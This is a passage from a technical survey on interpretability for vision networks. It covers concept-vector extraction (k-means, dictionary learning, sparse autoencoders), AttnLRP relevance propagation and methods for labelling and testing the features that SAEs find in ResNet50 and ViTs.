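The following controls take little compute compared with retraining, and they also suit tests that remove single features or concepts instead of pixels. All methods should use the same network, images, class, score, patch size and number of steps.

1. Run several random orders. If a map doesn't clearly beat them, its rank among other maps means little.
2. Use two reference inputs with different weaknesses, such as a constant colour and a blurred copy. For a vision transformer, attention masking can serve as one of them. If the order of two methods changes with the reference, the result is that neither is generally better.
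3. Report both curves, not just their areas. A map that does very well on one test and very badly on the other needs further checks, such as the black-image test.
4. Give intervals across images, calculated from the difference between two methods on each image. Suppose the deletion areas on three images are .30, .50 and .70 for one map and .25, .45 and .65 for another. The intervals around the two means overlap widely, yet the second map is better by .05 every time. Repeated runs of a randomised method on the same images, like the three behind the error margins in Petsiuk and colleagues' results, don't capture this variation. For claims about an architecture, the intervals also have to cover several trained copies of the network.

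## Extracting the concepts in each layer

The directions that recur in a layer across many images show what a PFV in that layer represents, which pixel maps cannot determine. Each of these directions is a concept vector, and together they form the layer's dictionary.

### Sampling the PFVs

At the end of its first stage, ResNet50 has 56×56 = 3,136 PFVs per image, or about 157 million for 50,000 images. Kim and colleagues keep only one PFV per image. Both their 2026 paper and the earlier *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) draw it with a probability proportional to its contribution to the logit. The 2024 paper used the ImageNet validation images.

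Suppose the finch covers 5 of the 49 positions in the last layer, and each of those 5 contributes ten times as much as each background position. Uniform sampling would pick the finch in 10% of such images (5/49), while weighted sampling would pick it in 53% (50/94).

Weighting the sample this way has several drawbacks. The sample contains few PFVs from background such as the sky, yet a concept graph has to decompose every PFV of an image. A probability can't be negative, so positions that count against the class probably appear rarely or never. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a property found in only one class can supply at most 50 PFVs. Any errors in the attribution that supplied the weights also affect the sample.

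Other groups sample differently. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) average a ViT's tokens in 4×4 blocks and sample one block per image, favouring blocks near the centre. This method needs no attribution, but it assumes that the subject is usually in the middle of the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains on every token of every image, so it does not need to sample.

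### Four ways to find concept vectors

Write the $n$ sampled PFVs as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $C$ columns, one per channel. Every extractor in this section approximates it as a product:

$$X \approx U V^\top$$

The $K$ columns of $V$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ holds the coefficients of one PFV. A small reconstruction error is not enough to identify concepts, because any $C$ independent directions, such as the single channels, can reproduce every PFV exactly. Which directions count as concepts depends on the constraints on $U$ and $V$.

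**Matrix factorisation.** Early methods handled one class at a time. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues proposed in 2019, cuts the images of a class into segments and clusters the vectors that the network computes from them. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), factorises the activations of image crops instead and requires that neither $U$ nor $V$ contain negative numbers:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, V \ge 0} \|X - UV^\top\|^2$$

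Concepts can then add to each other but not cancel, which tends to yield recognisable parts. However, the activations must also be non-negative, so the method doesn't suit PFVs taken before the ReLU, such as those in *Decompose the Model*. Working class by class also makes it hard to see what classes share. *Decompose the Model* used one dictionary for the whole dataset, so it could show a "round head" concept that both the house finch and the junco, another small songbird, depend on.

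**Dictionary learning.** This method allows negative numbers and instead penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero:

$$\min_{V,\, U} \sum_p \Big( \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_p - V u_p\|^2 + \lambda \|u_p\|_1 \Big), \qquad \|v_j\| \le 1$$

Each concept vector $v_j$ has a limited length because otherwise the algorithm could avoid the penalty by making the coefficients tiny and the vectors huge. The algorithm alternates between improving $U$ with $V$ fixed and improving $V$ with $U$ fixed. This becomes very slow for large dictionaries, so Kim and colleagues did not use it for the last stage of ResNet50.

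**Bisecting k-means.** Clustering assigns each PFV to one group and uses the group's mean, or centroid, as the concept vector. It minimises the squared distances to the centroids:

$$\min \sum_p \|x_p - v_{c(p)}\|^2$$

where $c(p)$ is the cluster of PFV $p$. The bisecting version starts with all PFVs in one cluster, splits it in two, and keeps splitting clusters until there are $K$ of them. *Decompose the Model* argues that this suits PFVs because backgrounds form dense clusters while an important feature such as a beak may be spread thinly over a larger region. The 2026 paper describes its drawing of this uneven density as an illustration and not a measurement.

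A centroid is an average of complete PFVs, so k-means finds common combinations of concepts rather than the individual concepts. If a layer represents plumage as (1, 0), wire mesh as (0, 1) and plumage behind mesh as (1, 1), k-means needs three centroids to fit all the PFVs exactly, while dictionary learning needs only the first two vectors because the third is their sum.

**Sparse autoencoders.** An SAE learns the concept vectors together with a small network that computes the coefficients $z$ from the PFV $x$:

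$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_1)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the concept vectors, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. After training, one matrix multiplication and a ReLU give the coefficients of any new PFV. The penalty shrinks all the coefficients, including those that should be large. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients.

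SAEs often contain dead features, which never become active and therefore receive no gradient. The residual replacement study adds a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

### Writing a PFV as a few concepts plus a residual

K-means yields concept vectors but no useful coefficients, since it assigns each PFV to a single cluster. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the dictionary $V$ fixed and express each PFV as

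$$x_p = V u_p + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the residual, the part that the concepts don't explain. They find $u_p$ with Lasso regression, which minimises the dictionary learning objective over the coefficients alone:

$$u_p^* = \arg\min_{u_p} \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_p - V u_p\|^2 + \lambda\|u_p\|_1$$

In the toy layer, red plumage is at (1, 0), wire mesh at (0, 1) and twigs at (0.7, 0.7). For the ambiguous PFV (0.7, 0.7), Lasso with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives twigs a coefficient of about 0.90 and the other two zero. Fitting the PFV takes a coefficient near 1 with twigs alone, but coefficients that add up to nearly 1.4 with plumage and mesh, so twigs incur the smaller penalty. The penalty also leaves a residual of about (0.07, 0.07), even though the twigs vector matches the PFV exactly.

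The result depends on the lengths of the concept vectors as well as their directions. If the dictionary lists twigs as (0.35, 0.35), the coefficient has to be near 2, and Lasso uses plumage and mesh instead. K-means centroids differ in length, so Lasso favours the longer ones unless they are first scaled to the same length.

Lasso also allows negative coefficients, and it is hard to say what it means for a PFV to contain −0.5 of "twigs". SAEs with a ReLU in the encoder avoid this problem because their coefficients can't be negative.

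### The comparison on ResNet50

Kim and colleagues compared three extractors in eight blocks of ResNet50, with eight concepts per channel. They measured relative error, the length of the residual divided by the length of the PFV. The table gives this error and, in brackets, the approximate number of concepts with a non-zero coefficient per PFV, calculated from the published sparsity ratios. The first digit of each block name is the stage.

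| Block | Concepts | Dictionary learning | SAE | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,048 | .60 (10) | 1.90 (77) | .37 (11) |
| 2.0 | 4,096 | .61 (17) | 1.50 (87) | .46 (15) |
| 2.2 | 4,096 | .78 (18) | 1.25 (91) | .62 (16) |
| 3.0 | 8,192 | .65 (39) | 1.26 (129) | .56 (24) |
| 3.2 | 8,192 | .82 (20) | 1.53 (91) | .69 (27) |
| 3.4 | 8,192 | .79 (15) | 1.46 (61) | .66 (31) |
| 4.0 | 16,384 | not tested | .51 (129) | .61 (52) |
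| 4.2 | 16,384 | not tested | .48 (143) | .51 (105) |

K-means has the lowest error in six blocks, and the SAE has the lowest in the last two. Kim and colleagues therefore chose k-means for their concept graph of ResNet50.

Even the k-means errors are large. The squared relative error is the share of a PFV's squared length that the concepts leave unexplained. This share is 13% in block 1.1 and 47% in block 3.2, where the error is .69. If .69 is an average over many PFVs, the average unexplained share is at least 47%, because the mean of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the mean.

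In six of the eight blocks, the SAE does worse than predicting zero for every PFV, which gives an error of exactly 1 and uses no concepts. The SAE could have learned to predict zero by setting every coefficient and constant to zero, so errors of 1.25 to 1.90 suggest that the training failed or that the test PFVs differed from the training PFVs. The choice of metric may also contribute, because the relative error counts short and long PFVs equally, while the SAE's loss depends mostly on the long ones. These numbers are therefore weak evidence against SAEs in general.

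The comparison also favours the other two methods because Lasso searches for good coefficients separately for each PFV, while the SAE's encoder has to produce them in one step. Running Lasso on the SAE's concept vectors would have tested its dictionary separately from its encoder.

Dictionary learning also did surprisingly badly. In blocks 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0, k-means had a lower error with fewer active concepts, even though the k-means centroids, scaled to unit length, are a dictionary that dictionary learning could have found. Its optimiser probably stopped at a poor solution, but the choice of $\lambda$ may also have contributed.

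### Too few samples per concept

In the last stage, clustering groups 50,000 PFVs into 16,384 concepts, or about three PFVs per concept, compared with about 24 in the first stage. Some last-stage clusters may therefore contain only one or two PFVs, too few to treat their centroids as recurring concepts.

With so few samples, it matters whether the error comes from PFVs that the extractor has already seen. Suppose the PFVs of a cluster scatter independently around a true centre with variance $s^2$. If the centroid is the mean of $n$ of them, the expected squared distance to it is

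$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)s^2 \ \text{ for a member}, \qquad \Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)s^2 \ \text{ for a new PFV}$$

A new PFV has twice the squared error of a cluster member when $n = 3$, but only 9% more when $n = 24$. Combining several centroids with Lasso changes these ratios, but new PFVs would still have larger errors. Kim and colleagues mention no held-out PFVs, so the k-means errors may underestimate the error on new PFVs, especially in the last stage.

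The SAE needs even more data. With 16,384 concepts and 2,048 channels, it has about 67 million weights, and the paper's description suggests that it learned them from the same 50,000 PFVs. For the vision transformer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the same team trained SAEs on 500 million image patches per layer. But a shortage of data can't easily explain the whole result, because the ResNet50 SAE did best in the last stage, where it had the most weights to learn. Unless those errors were measured on the SAE's own training data, something else must have gone wrong in the earlier stages.

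A test based on the class prediction gives similar results. *Decompose the Model* inserted and deleted concepts in order of importance and recorded how ResNet50's accuracy changed. K-means generally had the largest gap between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The SAE did worst in the early layers, but it had the best insertion areas in the last stage and a larger gap than k-means in the later layers. The team still found the k-means concepts easier to name. In a grasshopper example, the k-means concepts matched parts such as the antennae and eyes, while the SAE's top concepts were ambiguous. The 2026 paper presents this example as an illustration, not as a reason for choosing k-means.

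*Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared five dictionary learning methods on four vision models at five levels of sparsity and found the opposite ranking, with SAEs reconstructing activations more accurately than the classical methods. The ResNet50 result therefore seems to depend on how that team trained and tested its extractors.

### SAEs in vision transformers

The strongest evidence for vision SAEs comes from the residual replacement study. It trained TopK SAEs on three ViTs of the same size: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. It trained the SAEs on tokens from the ImageNet training images and evaluated them on the validation images.

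The study kept only SAEs that left less than 15% of the squared length of the normalised tokens unexplained, or a relative error below .39. In the ResNet50 comparison, only k-means in block 1.1 would pass this threshold. The two sets of results come from different networks and normalisations, but they show that SAEs can reconstruct vision features well. Deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features to reach the threshold.

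To test whether people can understand the features, the study mixed SAE features with single neurons and hid which was which. The raters were the study's own team and 16 people without experience in the field. They saw the images and patches that activated each feature or neuron most strongly, and rated it as interpretable with "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). There were 640 such displays per layer. Both groups rated the SAE features clearly higher than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones because many of their features were abstract, such as the narrow space between two objects.

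The team also labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and checked each other's labels. Early layers mostly contained colours and lines, and later layers contained objects and their parts. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell within a single patch. A feature five layers later responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

These ratings show that people can recognise a pattern in a feature's strongest examples. Weaker activations may reflect a different pattern, and a recognisable feature may have little effect on the prediction. The study compared SAE features only with neurons, so it provides no evidence that SAEs find clearer concepts than k-means.

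Early in the ViT, several of the features it found responded to curves, each at its own angle, and together they covered all angles. Angle is continuous, so the dictionary seems to have split one property into several features. Vielhaben and colleagues treat a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved surface in activation space, rather than a single direction. They find these surfaces by compressing the vectors to fewer dimensions and looking for dense regions, then score each PFV by its closeness to each surface. This may describe curves better, but the scores don't add up to the PFV, so the method can't replace concept vectors in a graph that needs such a sum. Vielhaben and colleagues designed it to compare networks, not to list their features.

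### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same PFVs about equally well. One run might learn a single vector for "red breast", while another might learn separate vectors for "red" and "breast feathers". *Archetypal SAE* found that slight changes to the training data led to very different SAE dictionaries, while the classical methods were more stable.

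The paper's remedy is to require that every concept vector be a weighted average of real activations $a_i$:

$$v_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, a_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

This keeps the concepts within the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the activations. A k-means centroid meets the same condition because it is an average that weights the activations in its cluster equally and all others at zero. Kim and colleagues cite this as another reason for using centroids, but they don't report testing whether a second run produces the same concepts.

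*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the archetypal SAE is stable because of how it is initialized, not because of its constraint. Training starts from k-means centroids, so separate runs begin with the same concept vectors. The paper tests this explanation by training an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids, without the constraint. It then pairs the concepts of different runs one to one, minimizing the total distance between partners. The table gives the results for DINOv2, where $R^2$ measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

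| SAE | Distance between runs (lower is better) | $R^2$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | .433 | .573 |
| Archetypal | .243 | .542 |
| Ordinary, shared k-means start | .068 | .570 |

Starting the runs from the same point made the ordinary SAE far more stable than the archetypal one and barely affected its reconstruction. The same pattern appeared in a language model. This is good evidence that the starting point accounts for the stability, but it doesn't make the concepts more trustworthy. Runs that start in the same place can agree simply because training never moves them far from it. A meaningful stability test has to vary the starting point as well as the images.

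Work on language models shows why such a test is useful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. Many features recurred across runs for the trained network, but few did for the random one, so recurrence helps distinguish what a network has learned from what an SAE can find in any set of vectors. The paper also found that features that don't recur can still receive plausible explanations, so high ratings from human viewers can't replace retraining.

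Two concept vectors can also point in nearly the same direction but affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features from different training runs and tested whether removing either feature in a pair had the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a match in an earlier layer is weaker evidence that both runs found the same concept.

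*Beyond SAEs* (2026) changes the extractor instead. It returns to sparse coding, the family of methods that includes dictionary learning, with the aim of extracting more consistent concepts.

### Choosing an extractor and recognising a bad dictionary

K-means is a reasonable choice for a sample of 50,000 PFVs, though probably with fewer concepts than Kim and colleagues used, because a dictionary of 2,000 would leave an average of 25 PFVs per concept in each layer. An SAE makes more sense with millions of PFVs, or when one needs coefficients for many images quickly. Non-negative factorisation suits a small study of one class, if the PFVs come from after the ReLU. A fair comparison of extractors should use held-out PFVs, the same number of active concepts for each method, and the same procedure for fitting the coefficients.

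A larger dictionary isn't always better, even with enough data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from CLIP and DINOv2 to human-annotated properties, then altered single properties and checked whether the matched features responded. Increasing the number of features relative to the number of channels sometimes made the agreement between features and properties worse.

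Several signs indicate that a dictionary is bad:

- **The residual is large on new PFVs.** Its length alone doesn't determine how much it matters, since a short residual can contain the one detail that separates two finches. It helps to replace the layer's PFVs with their reconstructions and run the rest of the network. If the class score changes a lot, the dictionary is missing evidence.
- **Many concepts are dead or nearly so.** A concept that is active in only one or two images doesn't recur, whatever its examples look like.
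- **Some concepts are near-duplicates.** If two concept vectors are identical, Lasso's penalty is the same whether one gets a coefficient of 1 or each gets 0.5, so the split is arbitrary. An important concept can then look like two minor ones and drop out of a graph that shows only the top few.
- **Retraining produces different concepts.** One should repeat the extraction with another random start and another sample of images, then match the two dictionaries. Any concept without a close partner in the second dictionary is a poor basis for a claim about the network.

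## Labelling a concept by the pixels behind it

A concept vector is only a list of numbers, so someone has to work out what it stands for and name it. Researchers usually run many images through the network, pick out the patches where the concept is most active and look for what they share. If an SAE feature's strongest patches all show beaks, they label the feature "beak".

### Why the most active patch can mislead

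This practice assumes that a feature is active in the same patch as whatever activated it. In a convolutional network that is often roughly true, because influence concentrates around a PFV's own position. In a ViT, attention can bring in content from any patch, so the active token may be far from the pixels that activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature labelled "despair". In one photograph it is most active on a patch of bare floor, while the evidence for it, some spilled pills, is elsewhere. Features like this, whose activity is scattered over patches that don't match their meaning, are called dispersed features below.

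The class token makes the problem worse because it has no position in the image. One can list the images that most activate a class-token feature, but there is no most active patch to look at.

A map of the evidence can correct a wrong location, but it can't separate properties that share the same pixels. A patch of speckled plumage, for example, has a colour, a texture and a density of spots, and a feature may encode only one of them. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two SAE features that are active on nearly identical images and regions, even though one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other encodes how dense it is.

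### Carrying relevance back through attention

Finding the pixels behind a token requires tracing it back through every attention step. Ordinary LRP divides relevance in proportion to what each input added to a sum, which doesn't cover three operations in a transformer: the product of attention weights and values, the softmax, and normalisation. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each. Going backwards, relevance reaches these operations in the following order.

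**Attention times values.** Entry $p$ of the output for token $j$ is $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, where $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, and $V_{ip}$ is an entry of token $i$'s value vector. AttnLRP first divides the relevance $R_{jp}$ of the output among the terms of this sum in proportion to their size. It then gives half of each term's part to the weight and half to the value:

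$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a token attends to two patches with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are single numbers, 1 and 6. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, the first patch's weight and value get 0.4 each. The second patch's get 0.6 each, because it contributed more to the output despite receiving a fifth of the attention.

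**Softmax.** The attention weights $s_i$ come from raw scores $x_i$, the scaled products of queries and keys. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function at the actual scores, which gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

In the example, scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The first score gets a relevance of 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 1.0) ≈ −0.55, and the second gets zero. The first score's relevance is negative because a higher score for the first patch would draw attention away from the second and lower the output. The two relevance values don't add up to the 1.0 that entered the step. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance again splits in half between them.

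Layer normalisation divides each token by a measure of its own spread. Doubling the token also doubles the spread, so the output hardly changes. A linear approximation at the actual token therefore assigns almost all the relevance to the bias and almost none to the token. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant, so each entry keeps its relevance.

The remaining steps use existing rules. An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through. Linear layers follow the usual proportional rule. For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues use a variant called the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. The whole calculation takes about as long as one backward pass.

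### What rollout and gradients miss

Attention rollout uses only the attention matrices, so it leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. In the example with two patches, it would give the first patch four times the weight of the second. It also produces one map per token, so all SAE features active at a token would get the same explanation.

A plain gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and it is very noisy in deep transformers. Multiplying it by the input doesn't solve this. Across a normalisation step, the resulting scores nearly cancel out, for the same reason that AttnLRP needs a special rule there.

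Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/16 with ImageNet. They removed patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
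| CP-LRP | 2.53 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, which includes the γ-rule | 6.19 |

KernelSHAP estimates contributions from many altered copies of the image. CP-LRP is an older form of LRP for transformers that sends no relevance through the softmax. Adding the γ-rule, which reduces noise in the linear layers, raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, with its new softmax rule, adds only another 0.13, so most of the advantage for this ViT comes from the noise reduction. Achtibat and colleagues state that the strength of the γ-rule needs careful tuning in ViTs.

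*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that *AttnLRP*'s rule for products can give different results for two ways of computing the same function, and confirms this in attention layers without a softmax. Such a layer multiplies queries, keys and values, and its output is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. If queries and keys are multiplied first, the values get half of the relevance and the queries a quarter. If keys and values are multiplied first, the queries get half and the values a quarter. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to LRP in general, but here it is harder to dismiss by saying that the difference reflects how the network really works, since the order of multiplication can be a programmer's choice.

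The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances from −0.55 and 0 to about −0.95 and 0.40.

### From one SAE feature to the pixels

Kim and colleagues call their labelling method concept-anchored feature explanation (CAFE). It uses the iERF of a feature as the basis for its label:

1. Run an image through the ViT and the SAE, and choose a token where the feature is active.
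2. Start with the feature's activation as the relevance to be explained.
3. Pass it back through the SAE's encoder to the entries of the token. If the encoder weights are (0.5, 1) and the token is (4, 1), the activation is 3, and the two entries get relevances of 2 and 1.
4. Use AttnLRP to carry the relevance back through the layers to the image patches.
5. Merge the scores of each patch's channels into one number.
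6. Repeat this for other images that activate the feature, and name what the highlighted patches have in common.

A class-token feature needs no special treatment, because relevance flows back from the class token as it does from any other token. For example, the iERFs of a feature that Kim and colleagues label "green image" cover green regions all over the picture.

The 2025 paper by Han and colleagues introduced the method as Causal Feature Explanation. The 2026 version drops the word "causal" and disclaims formal causal identification. This description is more accurate, because the method divides an activation among patches rather than changing a patch and observing the effect.

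### The insertion experiment

The team tested the method on CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and cuts the image into patches of 14×14 pixels. They took features from SAEs they had trained on 500 million patches per layer, and ran insertion tests on a blank image, scored by the feature's own activation.

The baseline ranked patches by how active the feature was at each one. Kim and colleagues compared it with iERFs computed using AttnLRP, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. The iERFs generally recovered the activation faster than the baseline. AttnLRP had the largest area under the curve, and integrated gradients came close. According to the 2025 paper, iERFs also gave a modest improvement for features whose activity was already in the right place.

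The comparison with the baseline is less impressive than it sounds, because activation ranking wasn't designed to identify the input that a feature depends on. It shows where the feature is present after many layers of mixing. It fails almost by definition for dispersed features, and it can't rank the patches at all for a class-token feature. The close result between AttnLRP and integrated gradients is more informative, because both methods are meant to identify the input behind a feature. It suggests that tracing a feature back to the image matters more than which of these two methods is used. Random patches and patches ranked by attention would also have been useful baselines.

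Insertion alone also doesn't show whether the feature needs the highlighted patches, and a mostly blank image is unfamiliar to CLIP. More importantly, a good insertion score supports the choice of patches but not the words used to describe them.

### "Three", "knight armor" and "despair"

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with several features from the later layers.

- **"Three" (layer 22).** The most active patches lie in seemingly arbitrary places. The iERFs mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in the last.
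- **"Knight armor" (layer 20).** The most active patches come from scenes with knights, which leaves open whether the feature encodes the knight, the horse or the castle. The iERFs concentrate on the metal surfaces.
- **"Despair".** The iERF marks the spilled pills. The 2025 paper adds that the feature becomes active only when pills appear together with a frowning face.

The iERFs make all three labels more plausible, but the team selected the examples, and a few images can fit many labels. "Three" could also be "a small group of separate objects". The digit on the ball is evidence against that reading, but it appears in only one image. Pictures of two and four objects would test which label fits better. "Despair" goes well beyond the evidence. The pixels show pills and a face, which "medicine and illness" would fit equally well. CLIP learned from captions, so it could have an emotional concept,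 but the iERF can't establish that.

To find out how common dispersed features are, Kim and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They flagged a feature as dispersed if its most active patches didn't match its iERF. Before layer 9 they found few, all of them class-token features. The share then rose to a peak of about 14% in layer 22. The usual labelling method is therefore adequate for most patch features in this model, even late in the network. The scarcity of early dispersed features also fits poorly with one of the team's reasons for developing CAFE, that transformers mix distant content early on, although early attention may well do so.

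The 14% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Finding 14 cases in 100 gives a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 22% even if the features are a random sample, and they may not be. The team used Matryoshka SAEs, which usually learn nested dictionaries. The first features must reconstruct the tokens without the later ones, so they tend to be the broadest. The team concedes that the inspection was subjective. It also treated the iERF as the correct location, so any error in AttnLRP could make an ordinary feature look dispersed.

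### Merging channels with a norm

AttnLRP scores each channel of a patch separately, but a map needs one number per patch. Kim and colleagues take the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which removes the signs. Suppose one patch has scores of 3 and −3, and another has scores of 2 and 1. The first patch contributes a total of 0 to the feature and the second contributes 3, but the norm ranks the first higher, at 4.2 against 2.2. A patch that only suppresses the feature can also rank high, and someone labelling the feature would then mistake evidence against it for evidence in its favour.

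The choice of the norm is odd because the same team criticises LRP for needing an arbitrary rule to combine channels. Their objection concerned explaining a whole PFV with many channels, whereas CAFE explains a single number, the feature's activation. LRP is designed to make the patch scores add up to that number, apart from what the bias terms absorb. A plain sum would preserve both this total and the signs. It may produce noisier maps, which would be a practical reason for the norm, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

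### Register tokens

Some dispersed features may have a more specific cause than the general mixing of content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large ViTs use a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. These tokens mostly lie in uniform background areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours contain. Their vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, they make up 2.37% of all tokens and emerge around layer 15 of 40.

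Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens from this model to find out what they contain:

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

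High-norm tokens have lost much of the information about their own position but contain nearly as much information about a bird's species as the class token does. Their advantage over ordinary tokens depends heavily on the task and is small for ImageNet classes. Training models with registers, a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, eliminated the high-norm patch tokens.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the effect to a small number of neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly available version of CLIP, high-norm tokens appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer consistently have large activations at those tokens. The team could move the high-norm tokens to any position, including an extra token outside the image, by copying the highest activation of such neurons to the new position and setting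 them to zero elsewhere. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the architecture in the CAFE experiment, kept its ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% when the high-norm tokens were moved to the extra token.

A feature that encodes something about the whole scene could well be most active on a high-norm token. The bare floor in the "despair" example is the kind of place where these tokens occur, and dispersed patch features appear at a similar relative depth in the network. This is only an inference, but Jiang and colleagues' method offers a direct test. If the "despair" activation moves from the floor to the extra token, its position on the floor was no guide to what the feature encodes. CAFE would still be useful, because labelling the feature would still require knowing which pixels it depends on. But the explanation for dispersed features would change from gradual mixing in all tokens to storage of scene-wide information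 in a few.

Finding these tokens requires measuring the length (norm) of their vectors, because an attention map alone can't identify them. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated Darcet and colleagues' analysis on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), and found tokens in DINOv2-L that received very strong attention without having unusual length. Model size isn't a reliable guide either, since the smaller OpenCLIP-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

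### Whether a label predicts anything

A good label should let someone predict how active the feature will be on images they haven't seen. Gu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 SAE features per setting, with five pairs of new images for each feature. The images in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some form of explanation and chose the image it expected to have the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for features of DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds.

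| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most active images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Most active images and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Most and least active images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The same language model had generated the text labels from the images that activated the feature most strongly. On birds and cars, these labels were only 9 to 13 points better than guessing. Examples with low activation helped much more than the edited images, probably because they show what the feature doesn't respond to.

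The edited images are the paper's own contribution. Gu and colleagues strengthen or weaken one feature in the patch tokens and use a separate network to turn the altered tokens back into a picture. If only the density of the spots changes, the feature probably represents density. The edits added 1 to 3 points on birds and cars but made the predictions for DINOv3 on ImageNet slightly worse. The study didn't include iERFs, so we don't know how much CAFE would improve such predictions.

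For class-token features, Gu and colleagues look for supporting patch features in the layer before the last. They compute the gradient $g_p$ of the class-token feature at each patch $p$, multiply it by the concept vector $w_k$ of patch feature $k$ and by that feature's activation $z_{p,k}$, and add up the absolute values:

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big|\, z_{p,k}\; g_p^\top w_k \,\big|$$

The features with the highest $\sigma_k$ describe the class-token feature in terms of simpler ones. This description complements CAFE, which shows where the evidence lies but not which of its properties matter.

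### A routine for checking a label

1. **Look at more than the strongest examples.** Include images with medium and zero activation. A label that fits only the top few may describe an extreme case of something broader.
2. **Compute the iERF in two ways.** AttnLRP and integrated gradients should highlight similar patches, and so should the norm and the plain sum of the channel scores. If they don't, the location is too uncertain to support a label.
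3. **Measure the length of the active token.** If it is far longer than most tokens in that layer, its position probably has no meaning.
4. **Cover the highlighted patches.** The feature's activation should fall much further than when one covers the same number of random patches. Repeat this with a second fill.
5. **Predict new images.** Someone who knows only the label should choose the more active image in each of at least 20 pairs. Guessing gets 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. The pairs should include near misses, such as two or four objects for "three" and shiny cookware for "knight armor".
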